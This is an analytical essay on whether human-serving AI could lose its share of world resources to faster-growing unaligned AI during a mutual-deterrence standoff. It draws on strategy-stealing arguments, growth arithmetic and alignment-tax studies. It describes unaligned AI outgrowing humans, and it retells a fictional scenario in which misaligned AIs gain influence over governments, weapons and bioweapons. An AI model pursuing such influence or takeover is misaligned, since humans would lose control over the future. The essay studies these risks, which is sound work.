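# How human-serving AI could lose ground to unaligned AI through slower growth when neither side can safely attack

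## Strategy-stealing, proportional shares and a standoff without attack

Human-serving AI, also called aligned AI, tries to do what the people it works for want. Unaligned AI pursues goals that people did not intend and do not share. Most writing about the danger of unaligned AI concerns takeover, in which the AI seizes control by force or deceit. A less familiar possibility is that the two kinds of AI coexist, neither can safely attack the other, and the unaligned side still gains a growing share of the total because it grows faster. Whether this could happen depends on whether serving people is a handicap in a long peaceful competition. The usual starting point is an argument that serving people is not a handicap.

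In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) begins with a simple case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that each side roughly keeps its share, so that at least 99% of the universe's resources go, in expectation, to things that humans like. A side's *share* is its fraction of all the resources and other influence that can shape the long-run future. This includes money and computers, as well as a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop.

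That is less obvious than it sounds, because a small party can be cleverer or more ruthless than a large one, and many small parties have become large.

### Taylor's theorem

To argue that shares should hold, Christiano draws on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which studies games in which players divide a fixed prize. Each player submits one action, and the actions, together with some unknown fact about the world, determine each player's fraction of the prize. No fraction is negative and the fractions always add up to one, hence "unit-sum". The game is symmetric if the players' names make no difference, so two players who swap actions also swap payoffs. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

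Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is any whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows how the other side chooses its actions, it has a strategy that gets it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

To prove this, call the large coalition the majority and everyone else the minority. The majority has at least k − 1 times as many members as the minority, so it can form k − 1 groups of the minority's size, perhaps with some players left over. Each group independently picks its actions at random from the same probability distribution that the minority uses. By symmetry, the minority and these k − 1 groups all expect the same fraction of the prize. These k fractions cannot add up to more than one, so the minority expects at most 1/k, and the majority gets the rest.

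In Christiano's case, k = 100. Suppose there are 1,000 players, 10 of them unaligned AIs. The other 990 form 99 groups of ten, and each group copies the AIs' strategy. Each of the 100 groups then expects 1% of the prize, so the human side expects 99%. Copying protects the majority from getting less than its proportional share but doesn't win it any more than that.

Even that protection comes in steps. A coalition with half the players can secure half the prize, and a coalition with two-thirds can secure two-thirds, but a coalition somewhere in between can count on only half. A reply to Taylor's post showed that the shortfall is real, using a game for five people. Each picks red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays 1, and those who picked the less popular colour split the money equally. Two of the five form a pair and always pick one red and one blue. The other three can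 choose how to respond, and every response loses:

- If all three pick blue, the lone red player collects 4. The pair is up 3 after its own blue member has paid.
- If they split two blue and one red, the two reds collect 1.5 each. The pair is up 0.5, and the three are down 0.5 between them.

Two of the three players can imitate the other pair, but the third has no partner and loses to both pairs. Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by five makes the payoffs add up to one. On that scale, the three make up 60% of the players but can get at most 50% of the total payoff (own calculation). In larger versions of the game, a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players can get at most half.

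The steps hardly matter for a very small minority, because few players are left over, but they matter more as the minority grows. Theorem 2 caps an unaligned side with 1% of the players at 1% of the prize, one with 30% at a third, and one with 40% at a half (own calculation, taking the largest k that the majority's size allows). Once the unaligned side has more than half the players, the human side has no guarantee. Taylor's Theorem 1 describes symmetric games in which a majority takes nearly everything. In these games, the prize goes to whoever names the most popular item on a long list, and the majority secretly agrees on an item at random. A human side that slipped from 60% to 40% of the players would lose the guarantee of Theorem 2 as well as a third of its share.

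The theorem applies only as far as its assumption of symmetry holds, which amounts to saying that equal players can get equal results. Taylor noted that in the real world the action that gains resources depends on a player's circumstances, so an "action" has to mean something like a general method for turning those circumstances into resources. It is unclear how a player could infer such a method from a rival's behaviour in order to copy it.

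Another difficulty is that the strategy-stealing argument assumes a fixed prize. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that real conflicts can shrink the total. A group can then threaten to destroy value unless it gets its way. A small group also has less reason than a large one to contribute to public goods, such as keeping the risk of extinction low, although it benefits from them just as much. Both cases favour the minority, and the majority can't remove that advantage by copying the minority's strategy.

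Taylor's game also has just one round, so players never reinvest their gains. The theorem therefore does not cover competition through growth, where the same small handicap applies every year.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano needs what he calls the *strategy-stealing assumption* to apply Taylor's result about games to the world. It holds that a human group can gain influence over the long-run future about as successfully as an unaligned AI of similar size, whatever strategy the AI uses. The humans' influence has to be *flexible*, meaning that they can decide later what to finally use their resources and control for. People, unlike an AI with the goal of making paperclips, don't yet know what they want in the long run, so a strategy that locked in one outcome would be of little use to them.

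The assumption is plausible for ordinary ways of gathering resources. Christiano argues that if an unaligned AI makes money, an aligned AI can make money by exactly the same method and put it in a different account. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) imagines a utilitarian, who maximizes happiness, competing with a machine that maximizes paperclips. Both should grab the same resources in the same way, so nobody could tell them apart until the end, when they use those resources to build happy minds or paperclips.

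The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of board games, where mathematicians prove that the second player in certain symmetric games has no sure win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any harmless move and then use that strategy too. The word "stealing" misleads people, because the argument involves no spying. Christiano, replying to comments on the essay, said he pictured the aligned AI running whatever procedure its rival had used to find a strategy, rather than watching the rival and imitating it.

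Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in that discussion, doubted that human-serving AI could match an unaligned AI's strategy. He argued that an unaligned AI plans towards a fixed long-term goal, while an AI that defers to its users has no such goal, and its users may not see why some obscure resource is worth having. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A person may know that the program is taking up better positions and still be unable to do anything about it, short of handing every move to another program that plays only to win. Christiano answered that successful alignment ought to supply a procedure as good as the unaligned one, since an AI that understood this argument would know that its users wanted the resources everyone else was gathering. That seems to describe the goal correctly, but it doesn't show that the goal can be reached, and Christiano himself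 ranks failure to align AI as the most important way in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

His essay lists ten others: values drifting from one generation to the next, institutions escaping human control, humans being physically fragile, humans being open to persuasion, some values being more persuasive than others, bargaining that rewards threats, recklessness, agents with simple goals coordinating more easily, complications from simulated worlds, and human preferences about things other than long-run influence.

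Christiano therefore concludes that the assumption "isn't really true", but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on, with the failures treated as separate problems to solve. A poll on the essay's AI Alignment Forum page asked how likely it was that the approximation was good enough. The 23 answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28% (own calculation), and only four were above 50%. The respondents were self-selected readers of a specialist forum, so the poll is evidence that people who know the assumption disagree about it, but not much more.

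Carlsmith thinks the assumption "may well be false in important ways". He distinguishes its failure from competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race that both countries would rather avoid. All parties want to escape that kind of competition, so there is at least some hope that they will come to an agreement. When strategy-stealing fails, however, one party is winning *because* of what it values, and it may have no reason to agree to anything. Carlsmith's extreme example is an agent that wants growth for its own sake, which would turn down any deal to slow down.

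### A standoff in which neither side attacks

The argument so far leaves out the use of force, which is a large omission. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources might try to destroy the other 99% in a single attack, particularly if nobody knew it existed. If the attack succeeded, the starting shares would be irrelevant. Studying the effect of growth alone therefore requires assuming that something rules out attack.

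A *deterrence standoff* is a situation in which neither side attacks because each expects to lose more from retaliation than it could gain. Deterrence therefore depends on what a side can still do after it has been hit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surprise attack would win the attacker 10 units of resources, and that the victim's surviving weapons would then destroy 40 units of the attacker's. The attacker would lose 30 units overall, so a side that cares about its resources would not attack. If the surprise attack could destroy those weapons first, the attacker would keep the 40 units and the standoff would collapse. The victim also has to know whom to hit back, so an AI in hiding is not deterred in the same way as one whose data centres have known locations.

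A side's power to retaliate need not be proportional to its share. An AI with few computers and an engineered plague could deter a civilisation a hundred times its size. Christiano notes that humans are especially exposed to such threats because an aligned AI, unlike a paperclip-maximising one, has living people to protect. Machines also have vulnerable infrastructure, however.

Deterrence rules out attack, but each side can still build factories, do research, trade, copy itself onto more computers and settle unowned territory. The definition doesn't require the two sides to do these things equally fast. The difference between their growth rates is the *growth gap*. A change in shares caused by a growth gap, without attack or theft, is *share drift*.

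The standoff also deprives the human side of its best remedy, which is to shut unaligned AI down. Christiano observes that a large majority can often stop a minority from doing something harmful, as well as copy its strategy. Rohin Shah, summarising the essay in its comments, gives the example of humans coordinating to shut down unaligned systems. Humans with 99% of the resources and no fear of reprisal would naturally do this. But shutting down an AI that can retaliate is an attack on it, and in a standoff neither side can safely attack. The majority has to match its rival's growth instead, so it depends more on the strategy-stealing assumption than it does in Christiano's essay.

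Shah questioned the starting point. If people have solved alignment, hold 99% of resources and aren't fighting among themselves, he expected them to keep at least 99%. He found it harder to see how the world would get there, because in the scenarios that worried him, alignment fails and unaligned AI gets most of the resources. He allowed one route, in which people mostly solve alignment but someone still builds unaligned AI, by accident or on purpose. The 99% is best taken as an illustration, since the argument about growth works from any starting share. If the human side starts with a lower share, a smaller loss makes it the minority.

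### The argument in five premises

No one premise below is new. Christiano and Carlsmith each supply parts of the argument, and the arrangement is a reconstruction.

1. Deterrence stops the two sides from attacking each other, but does not stop either from growing.
2. Unaligned AI grows faster than human-serving AI.
3. The growth gap lasts, and the human side cannot close it by copying what the faster side does.
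4. There is enough time, and enough room to grow into, for the gap to compound.
5. Final influence over the future follows share, and having a smaller share matters.

*Conclusion:* the human side ends with less influence than its starting proportion. In Christiano's case, that means less than 99%.

The human side could grow a thousandfold and still lose ground if the other side grew two-thousandfold.

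The second and third premises together deny the strategy-stealing assumption, at least for growth. If both sides could use every method of growing equally well, no gap in their growth rates could last. Even if Christiano is right that the assumption is *nearly* true, small advantages can add up. A single slight advantage for the unaligned side changes the final division only slightly, but if that side grows slightly faster in every period, the effect depends on how many periods there are.

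All five premises are open to dispute, though not equally.

The first is open to a substantial objection, even though it looks like little more than a definition. Threats that deter attack can also restrain growth. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by a forecasting group, the United States has an aligned AI called Elara-3. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained influence over the weapons and governments of other countries and prepared biological weapons. The sides make a deal instead of fighting. They first shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, then build a new AI to enforce the agreement, and finally let progress resume under a speed limit. They also fix shares of outer space in advance. If a standoff led to such a treaty, and the treaty held, there would be no drift. An author's note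 says that the deal could plausibly hold or break down, and that it is hard to predict which is more likely.

That scenario also counts against the second premise, that unaligned AI grows faster, which is where most of the argument's difficulty lies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargain because they expect to be outgrown. The United States has far more computing power, and they expect Elara-3 to become vastly more capable than they are soon. As unaligned AIs, they can break laws and act without permission, but these advantages don't make up for their lack of hardware. The scenario's starting conditions are invented, and it is not evidence about what would happen. It does show that being unaligned and growing faster are separate properties, so anyone who infers one from the other has to explain where the extra speed comes from. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk made the related point that strategy-stealing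 could also fail in ways that favour good values.

Disagreement about the third premise, that the gap lasts, goes back to the original discussion. Christiano grants that an AI which cares only about the long run has an edge over people who also want to live well now, but calls it a "one-time advantage" that does not change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai was not sure that it would happen only once, and added that even a single loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. A side's share keeps falling only if its disadvantage is recurring, lowering its growth rate for as long as it lasts, rather than a one-off reduction in size. Even then, the slower side may catch up by learning from the faster one.

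Less has been written about the fourth premise, time and room. Carlsmith reports meeting people who are confident that expanding civilisations will reach some maximum speed and that defenders will have the advantage in space. On that view, each side keeps whatever it reaches first, and a growth gap matters only until expansion reaches top speed. He does not share their confidence and says that the physics is outside his expertise.

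The fifth premise contains two claims. The first is that influence follows share, but bargaining can break that link. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get an even split. The majority cannot copy this threat. In AI Futures Project's scenario, Elara-3's side, which is the human side, would probably win a war but accepts a quarter of space because it dreads the war more than its opponents do. It loses the other three-quarters even though it has no growth disadvantage. The second claim is that a smaller share is a loss, which people may reject if they care more about how much they have than about their share of the total.

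## How unequal growth changes shares, and what trade and copying do to it

How fast a growth gap moves the two sides' shares is a matter of arithmetic, as long as both grow exponentially. Let H be the resources of the human-serving side and U those of the unaligned side. Suppose H grows at a constant rate g and U at g + d, so that d is the growth gap. A quantity growing at a constant rate multiplies by exp(rate × time), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Dividing one side by the other gives

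U(t)/H(t) = (U₀/H₀) × exp(d × t)

where U₀ and H₀ are the starting amounts. The common rate g cancels, so the whole economy could be growing at 3% a year or at 300% and the same gap would move the ratio equally fast. Taking logarithms gives ln(U/H) = ln(U₀/H₀) + d × t, which is a straight line with slope d.

In Christiano's case, the human side starts with 99 units and the unaligned side with 1, so the unaligned side must grow 99-fold relative to the human side to draw level. If it grows two percentage points a year faster, that takes ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 years. The table shows the human share over that period and beyond (own calculation, assuming a constant gap, continuous compounding, and no trade or copying).

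| Years | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 50 | 97.3% |
| 100 | 93.1% |
| 150 | 83.1% |
| 200 | 64.5% |
| 230 | 50% |
| 300 | 19.7% |
| 400 | 3.2% |

The ratio changes steadily, but the human share falls slowly at first and faster as it approaches parity. If s is the human share, the yearly fall is about d × s × (1 − s). At the start that is 0.02 percentage points a year, too little for anyone to notice in economic statistics. Near parity it is half a point a year. After 150 years, about two-thirds of the way to parity, the human side still holds 83%, so if it waited for an obvious decline before acting, it would have used up most of its time.

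Britain offers a rough historical comparison. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Growing a constant half a percentage point or so a year faster than the rest of the world would produce that rise (own calculation), although Britain's rise also involved attack and theft. As other countries industrialised, they began to grow faster than Britain, and Davidson puts its share today at about 3%.

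It is sometimes more useful to measure the time to parity in doublings than in years. To reach parity from 1%, the unaligned side must double about 6.6 more times than the human side does. If its growth rate is a tenth higher, say 33% a year against 30%, the human side doubles 66 times before parity, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰. There may not be room for that much growth. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy hits the Earth, so capturing all of it might raise output by a factor of a billion, or 30 doublings. If output stayed proportional to energy and expansion stopped at the solar system, the unaligned side would need a growth rate about 23% higher than the human side's to reach parity before the room ran out (own calculation). Faster growth for everyone uses up the available room sooner, and doesn't by itself make a small proportional advantage more dangerous.

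### One-off and recurring costs

A one-off loss of resources changes the ratio between the two sides only once. Suppose the human side loses 10% of its resources in becoming human-serving. It drops from 99 units to 89.1, and its share of the total falls from 99% to 98.9%. If both sides then grow at the same rate, the share stays at 98.9%. If the human side grows two percentage points a year more slowly, the two sides reach parity after about 225 years instead of 230.

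A recurring burden that lowers the human side's growth rate by half a percentage point does the same damage every 21 years for as long as it lasts.

An expense that recurs every year can act as a one-time cost, lowering output without slowing long-run growth. Suppose the human side always reinvests a share of its output that is a tenth smaller than its rival's. In standard models of today's economy, it ends up smaller than it would have been but eventually grows just as fast, because extra machines bring diminishing returns. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains that if the number of workers stays fixed, eventually they are all fully occupied running the machines that already exist. Long-run growth then comes from better technology and more workers. In the textbook version of the model, with a third of income going to the owners of capital, reinvesting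 a tenth less leaves output about 5% lower, and the gap does not widen after that (own calculation).

Advanced AI could remove the brake. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that when machines such as computers and robots substitute well enough for labour, an economy can grow indefinitely by accumulating them, even if technology doesn't improve. In the simplest model of this kind, the growth rate is the fraction of output reinvested times the output that each unit of capital produces. Reinvesting a tenth less then means growing a tenth more slowly, perhaps 27% a year rather than 30%. That gap would reduce the human side's share from 99% to half in about 153 years (own calculation, ignoring wear and tear). The same spending habit that causes a one-time loss of 5% in an economy with the brake would eventually make the human side lose its majority in an economy without it. Whether a handicap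 is one-off or recurring therefore depends on the kind of economy as well as on the handicap.

Growth gaps can also fade. The change in the ratio depends on the gap added up over all the years it lasts, and that total must reach 4.6 for parity. If the gap starts at two points and halves every 50 years, the total never exceeds 1.44, so the human share levels off at about 96% (own calculation).

### When growth speeds up with size

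Growth rates have been assumed constant so far, but over the very long run they have risen. Davidson's earlier report describes annual growth in world output rising from 0.03% to 0.3% over thousands of years, then to 3% over a few hundred. One explanation is a feedback loop in which ideas raise output, output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, since output can buy more AI systems, which do research and raise output again.

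Economists disagree widely about how much acceleration to expect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. It expects a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years once the two are comparable. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects forecasts from an extra 0.12% of growth a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30% a year or more. Sceptics stress that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production, a point that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes seriously. Davidson himself says that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

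If growth does accelerate, the arithmetic of shares changes completely. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate equals k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Davidson's intuition is that a lead measured in years stays fixed while a lead measured in output explodes. Take two countries on the same accelerating path, one of them 50% larger. At 3% growth, the larger is about 14 years ahead. It is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, but 14 years is now seven doublings, which makes it 128 times as large.

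The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson argues that the country leading in AI might gain such a lead through growth alone instead of the more obvious military route, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm.

Applying the same equation to human-serving and unaligned AI is at first reassuring, because a large head start is hard to overcome (own derivation). If the two sides grow separately, each with its own k, the equation implies 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt for each side, so its output reaches infinity at time 1/(kY₀). The side with the larger k × Y₀ gets there first and ends up with almost all the output. If the human side starts with 99 units and the unaligned side with 1, the unaligned side needs a k more than 99 times as large to get there first.

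An ordinary advantage in k is nowhere near enough. If the human side starts out growing at 3% a year and the unaligned side has twice its k, the unaligned side starts out growing at only 0.06% a year. After 30 years, the human side has grown tenfold and the unaligned side by less than 2%.

The factor of 99 comes from assuming that growth speeds up in full proportion to size. A weaker relationship protects the majority less. If the growth rate is k × Y^a, where a lies between 0 and 1, the same derivation shows that the 1% side needs a k more than 99^a times as large:

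| a | Effect of doubling in size on the growth rate | Advantage in k that the 1% side needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential growth) | none | any at all |
| 0.1 | up 7% | 1.6 times |
| 0.25 | up 19% | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | up 41% | 10 times |
| 1 | up 100% | 99 times |

Output can't become infinite, as *The Economics of p(doom)* points out, and energy supply, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow growth well before that. At best, the equation describes the years before growth meets its limits. Davidson expects a leader who reached the limits of technology to stop growing and others to catch up, unless the leader had first claimed unowned resources, such as those in space.

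There is some evidence that size helps growth. Kremer (1993) found in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that among societies with no technological contact, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. The end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. According to a passage reproduced in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, by 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia, and finally Tasmania, which lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. These are only four data points, and the ranking depends on the regions having been isolated. Two AI populations that shared a planet and bought each other's products would not be isolated.

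The human side also benefits from its size only if it functions as one economy. If its 99 units were split equally among ten blocs that shared nothing, each would have 9.9 units, and with a = 1 the unaligned side could outgrow any of them with a k about ten times theirs (own calculation).

### Trade

Trade is the first of four objections Davidson considers to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. Countries that trade extensively form one economic unit, so the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, everyone else could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is attainable, since the United States and its allies already have more than half, and an eightfold increase relative to everyone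 else, like Britain's, would bring the United States alone to about 72%.

In a standoff with an unaligned minority, this objection favours the human side, which starts with a share far above half. If growth speeds up with size, an unaligned AI that refused to trade would see its share shrink towards irrelevance, so it has little bargaining power. The human side could insist on terms that hold shares constant. Davidson remarks that such a deal would look natural and fair anyway.

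But that leverage depends on accelerating growth. If growth is exponential and the unaligned side has the higher rate, a boycott deprives it of the gains from trade but doesn't stop it from pulling ahead. The leverage also requires humans to act together. A single company that sells chips to an unaligned AI keeps the profit, while the resulting loss of share falls on everyone. Davidson describes the same problem inside the United States, where competing firms would sell technology abroad even if the country lost its lead as a result.

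Trade might equalise growth without anyone planning it. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, build a model in which each country makes different products and all of them trade. When a country accumulates capital unusually fast, it puts more of its products on the world market and their price falls. Further investment then earns lower returns, so the country's growth slows. Its extra demand also raises the price of other countries' products, which encourages them to invest. In the long run all countries grow at the same rate, and differences in saving or technology affect only their relative incomes. Even a small amount of trade produces this result. Acemoglu and Ventura also find signs of this mechanism in real data. Other things being equal, growing one percentage point faster is associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in export prices relative to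 import prices.

This probably carries over badly to AI. If it did carry over, every recurring cost would become a one-off cost. The mechanism fails if the two sides make perfect substitutes, because selling more then doesn't change a country's relative prices. Human-serving and unaligned AIs would both want energy, computers and robots, and either could learn to make all of them. Also, the mechanism works by making further investment less profitable. An unaligned AI that wants factories for its own purposes, not to sell their output, can keep building them whatever happens to export prices.

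The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover, for example, what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print chips. Davidson replies that the loss would be temporary. He imagines that the United States has more than half of world output and breaks off trade, and every country's output falls to a third of what it was. The US share wouldn't change, and if output were doubling every year or even every week, it would soon recover. The United States could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a better deal.

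An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources is in a weaker position, since it would be the one left without suppliers. But this too is a one-off loss. If isolation cut the AI's resources to a third and left the human side's unchanged, the AI could make up the loss in 55 years by growing two percentage points a year faster than the human side (own calculation). If it grew 50 points faster, it would need about two years.

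In an appendix, Davidson supposes that one AI company has $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world within nine months, before competitors match its AI, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI matches human abilities, and he would bet against anything much faster at that stage. He later added that the relevant moment might come after a further burst of software progress, which makes monthly doubling more plausible. A small unaligned AI could therefore overcome its disadvantage in size, but only with a very large technological lead that lasts for months.

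The objection about precedent is that if 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody. Davidson is not very worried, mainly because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a government can stop its own territory from splitting. Humans who excluded an unaligned AI from trade could unite around the obvious principle that AI should serve people, though they might still distrust each other, as rival states do. An unaligned AI made up of copies with one goal would have less reason to fear a split, but several unaligned AIs with different goals would face the same problem as the 51.

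### Copying

Davidson finds the remaining objection, *technological diffusion*, the most convincing. Diffusion is the spread of inventions to those who did not make them, by trade, copying or theft. It helps whoever is behind, because copying a discovery takes less effort than making it. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology, which is called catch-up growth. The same has happened in AI. Davidson mentions that the Chinese developer of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques, and that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar models easier to build even though OpenAI disclosed little.

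He also expects advanced AI to spread inventions through ordinary business. American AI might be brilliant at engineering, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Selling its advice to, say, a German manufacturer would be profitable, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any country would make one.

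Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disagreed in a reply to Davidson. He argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If one country's technology advances at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers will still need about as long as before to understand a new product, and it will be obsolete by the time they do. Secrets would also be safer once AIs do all the sensitive work, because no human would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could get a job among AIs in a data centre.

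Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought that sales and publications spread more technology than spies do. He also saw no reason why AI would speed up inventing more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo was picturing a different situation from Davidson, in which one country had superhuman AI and others had none, or had AI that was months behind. He accepted that copying might speed up nearly as much as invention if everyone had similar AI.

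A standoff between human-serving and unaligned AI looks more like Davidson's situation, because both sides have advanced AI and the human side has most of the computers. Kokotajlo's point about secrecy still applies, but unequally. An unaligned AI has no employees who might resign and talk, and no reason to publish, whereas human societies publish research, sell products to strangers and let engineers change jobs.

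*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI programme and a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. In the paper's main example, the follower starts six months behind, and copying supplies 81% of its initial progress and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. These numbers come from fitting the model to an imagined scenario, not from measurement. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have to rely on its own slow research towards the end. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, which matters for a human side that is large but technologically behind.

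If the leader keeps advancing, the follower doesn't catch up, but the gap settles at the size where copying exactly makes up for the follower's slower research. In Gan's model, that gap is the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own research speed, divided by the fraction of the gap that copying closes.

The same rule shows how copying could limit share drift (own derivation, applying the rule to the logarithm of each side's technology and assuming that resources are proportional to technology). If the human side's own inventions improve its technology two percentage points a year more slowly than its rival's, and copying closes 10% of the difference each year, the difference settles at 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. Human technology is then about 18% worse, and the human share falls from 99% to 98.8% and stays there. Without copying, the same growth gap would end the human side's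 majority in 230 years. If copying closes only 1% of the difference a year, human technology ends up 86% worse and the human share settles at about 93%.

*Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2017) reaches a similar result by another route, in a setting close to this one. In its model, some countries choose "cutthroat" capitalism, with large rewards for successful entrepreneurs and little protection for everyone else, which produces more innovation. Others choose "cuddly" capitalism, with more social insurance, and copy the cutthroat countries' inventions. In the long run, all of them grow at the same rate. The cuddly countries are poorer, but their people may be better off because they face less risk. In this model, a society can protect its members without falling ever further behind, provided that harsher societies keep inventing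 things and it can copy them.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, no country tries to increase its share at the others' expense, so none of them hoards inventions. An unaligned AI has good reason to keep its inventions to itself, so the model's results may not apply to it.

A side with worse technology can accumulate resources more slowly even if its technology improves at the same rate as its rival's. If resources are mostly machines that build more machines, better technology makes them multiply faster. If the human side's technology stayed 18% worse, its resources might grow at about 25% a year while its rival's grew at 30%, and its share would keep falling until both sides reached the limits of technology (own calculation, assuming growth is proportional to the level of technology).

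The other reason is that copying can favour the unaligned side. With 99% of the resources, the human side would probably make most of the discoveries at first, and the unaligned side would copy them. This undoes the protection that accelerating growth gave the majority. Suppose that ideas spread completely, so that each side's growth rate depends on the size of the whole world economy instead of its own. Each side then grows at a rate of its own k times H + U, and the side with the larger k gains share, however small the difference (own derivation). The advantage in k that the unaligned side needs falls from a factor of 99 to anything above 1. If its k is only a tenth larger, the human side still doubles 66 times before the two draw level, as under exponential growth, but those doublings come faster and faster.

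So a majority has a reason to guard its technology while it is inventing more than its rival, but to want all technology shared if it is inventing less. The human side could go from inventing more to inventing less during the standoff, possibly without noticing.

### Inventions and missing constraints

Copying also helps only when the human side is willing to use what it copies. Christiano's example of an aligned AI that makes money just as its rival does depends on the method being acceptable. If the unaligned AI designs a better solar cell, a human-serving AI can buy one, take it apart and manufacture its own. But if the unaligned AI's factory is cheaper to run because it dumps poison into a river, the human side already knows how to do the same. It filters its waste because people live downstream, and it can match its rival's costs only by removing the filter.

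Many cases lie in between, because a forbidden method can produce a usable result. An unaligned AI might find a drug by experimenting on people without their consent. A human-serving AI could not run those experiments, but once the drug is on sale, its chemists can analyse a pill and copy it. It gets the invention late, without breaking its own rules (whether people *should* use knowledge obtained in this way is a separate question). It can't copy the speed at which the unaligned AI finds the next drug. As long as the unaligned side keeps experimenting and its products keep reaching the market, the ban on such experiments delays the human side but doesn't make it fall further and further behind. The human side loses more if the unaligned AI keeps the drug to itself.

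A growth gap could therefore have two parts. Suppose the human side grows two percentage points a year more slowly, with 1.5 points due to inventions it can copy, closing 10% of the difference each year, and 0.5 due to a constraint it won't give up. The copyable part soon settles into a fixed technological lag, while the other part accumulates without limit. The human side then falls to half of the total in about 890 years instead of 230 (own calculation, same assumptions as before). If the constraint accounted for 1.5 points and copyable inventions for 0.5, it would take about 300 years.

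## The alignment tax as a cost to growth

The *alignment tax* is the most discussed of the constraints that might slow a human-serving AI. It is the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in making an AI human-serving rather than merely capable. Christiano, who helped to spread the term, thinks the tax matters because of competition. If everyone's property were secure, careful people could take their time even when rivals moved faster. But most resources in the universe are unclaimed, even in a deterrence standoff, and whoever develops technology faster will claim more of them.

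Language-model researchers took up the term in the early 2020s. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that simple ways of making a model helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce the performance of large models. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues reported a tax in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Training models to follow instructions lowered their scores on some tests of translation and reading comprehension, but mixing ordinary text back into the training greatly reduced the drop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study, which found similar drops. The best remedy they tried was merging models.

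Besides reducing performance, the alignment tax can require extra spending, cause delays, or lead developers to leave some training methods and designs unused. Any of these burdens can keep reducing the human-serving side's share, but only if it recurs and is larger than the unaligned side's burden for the same purpose.

### Lost performance

Most of the recent measurements concern damage to reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to reason at length before answering. They then trained it on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses, using either of two datasets. The responses in DirectRefusal had a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal, while those in SafeChain had long reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested the resulting models on mathematics and science problems,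 and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

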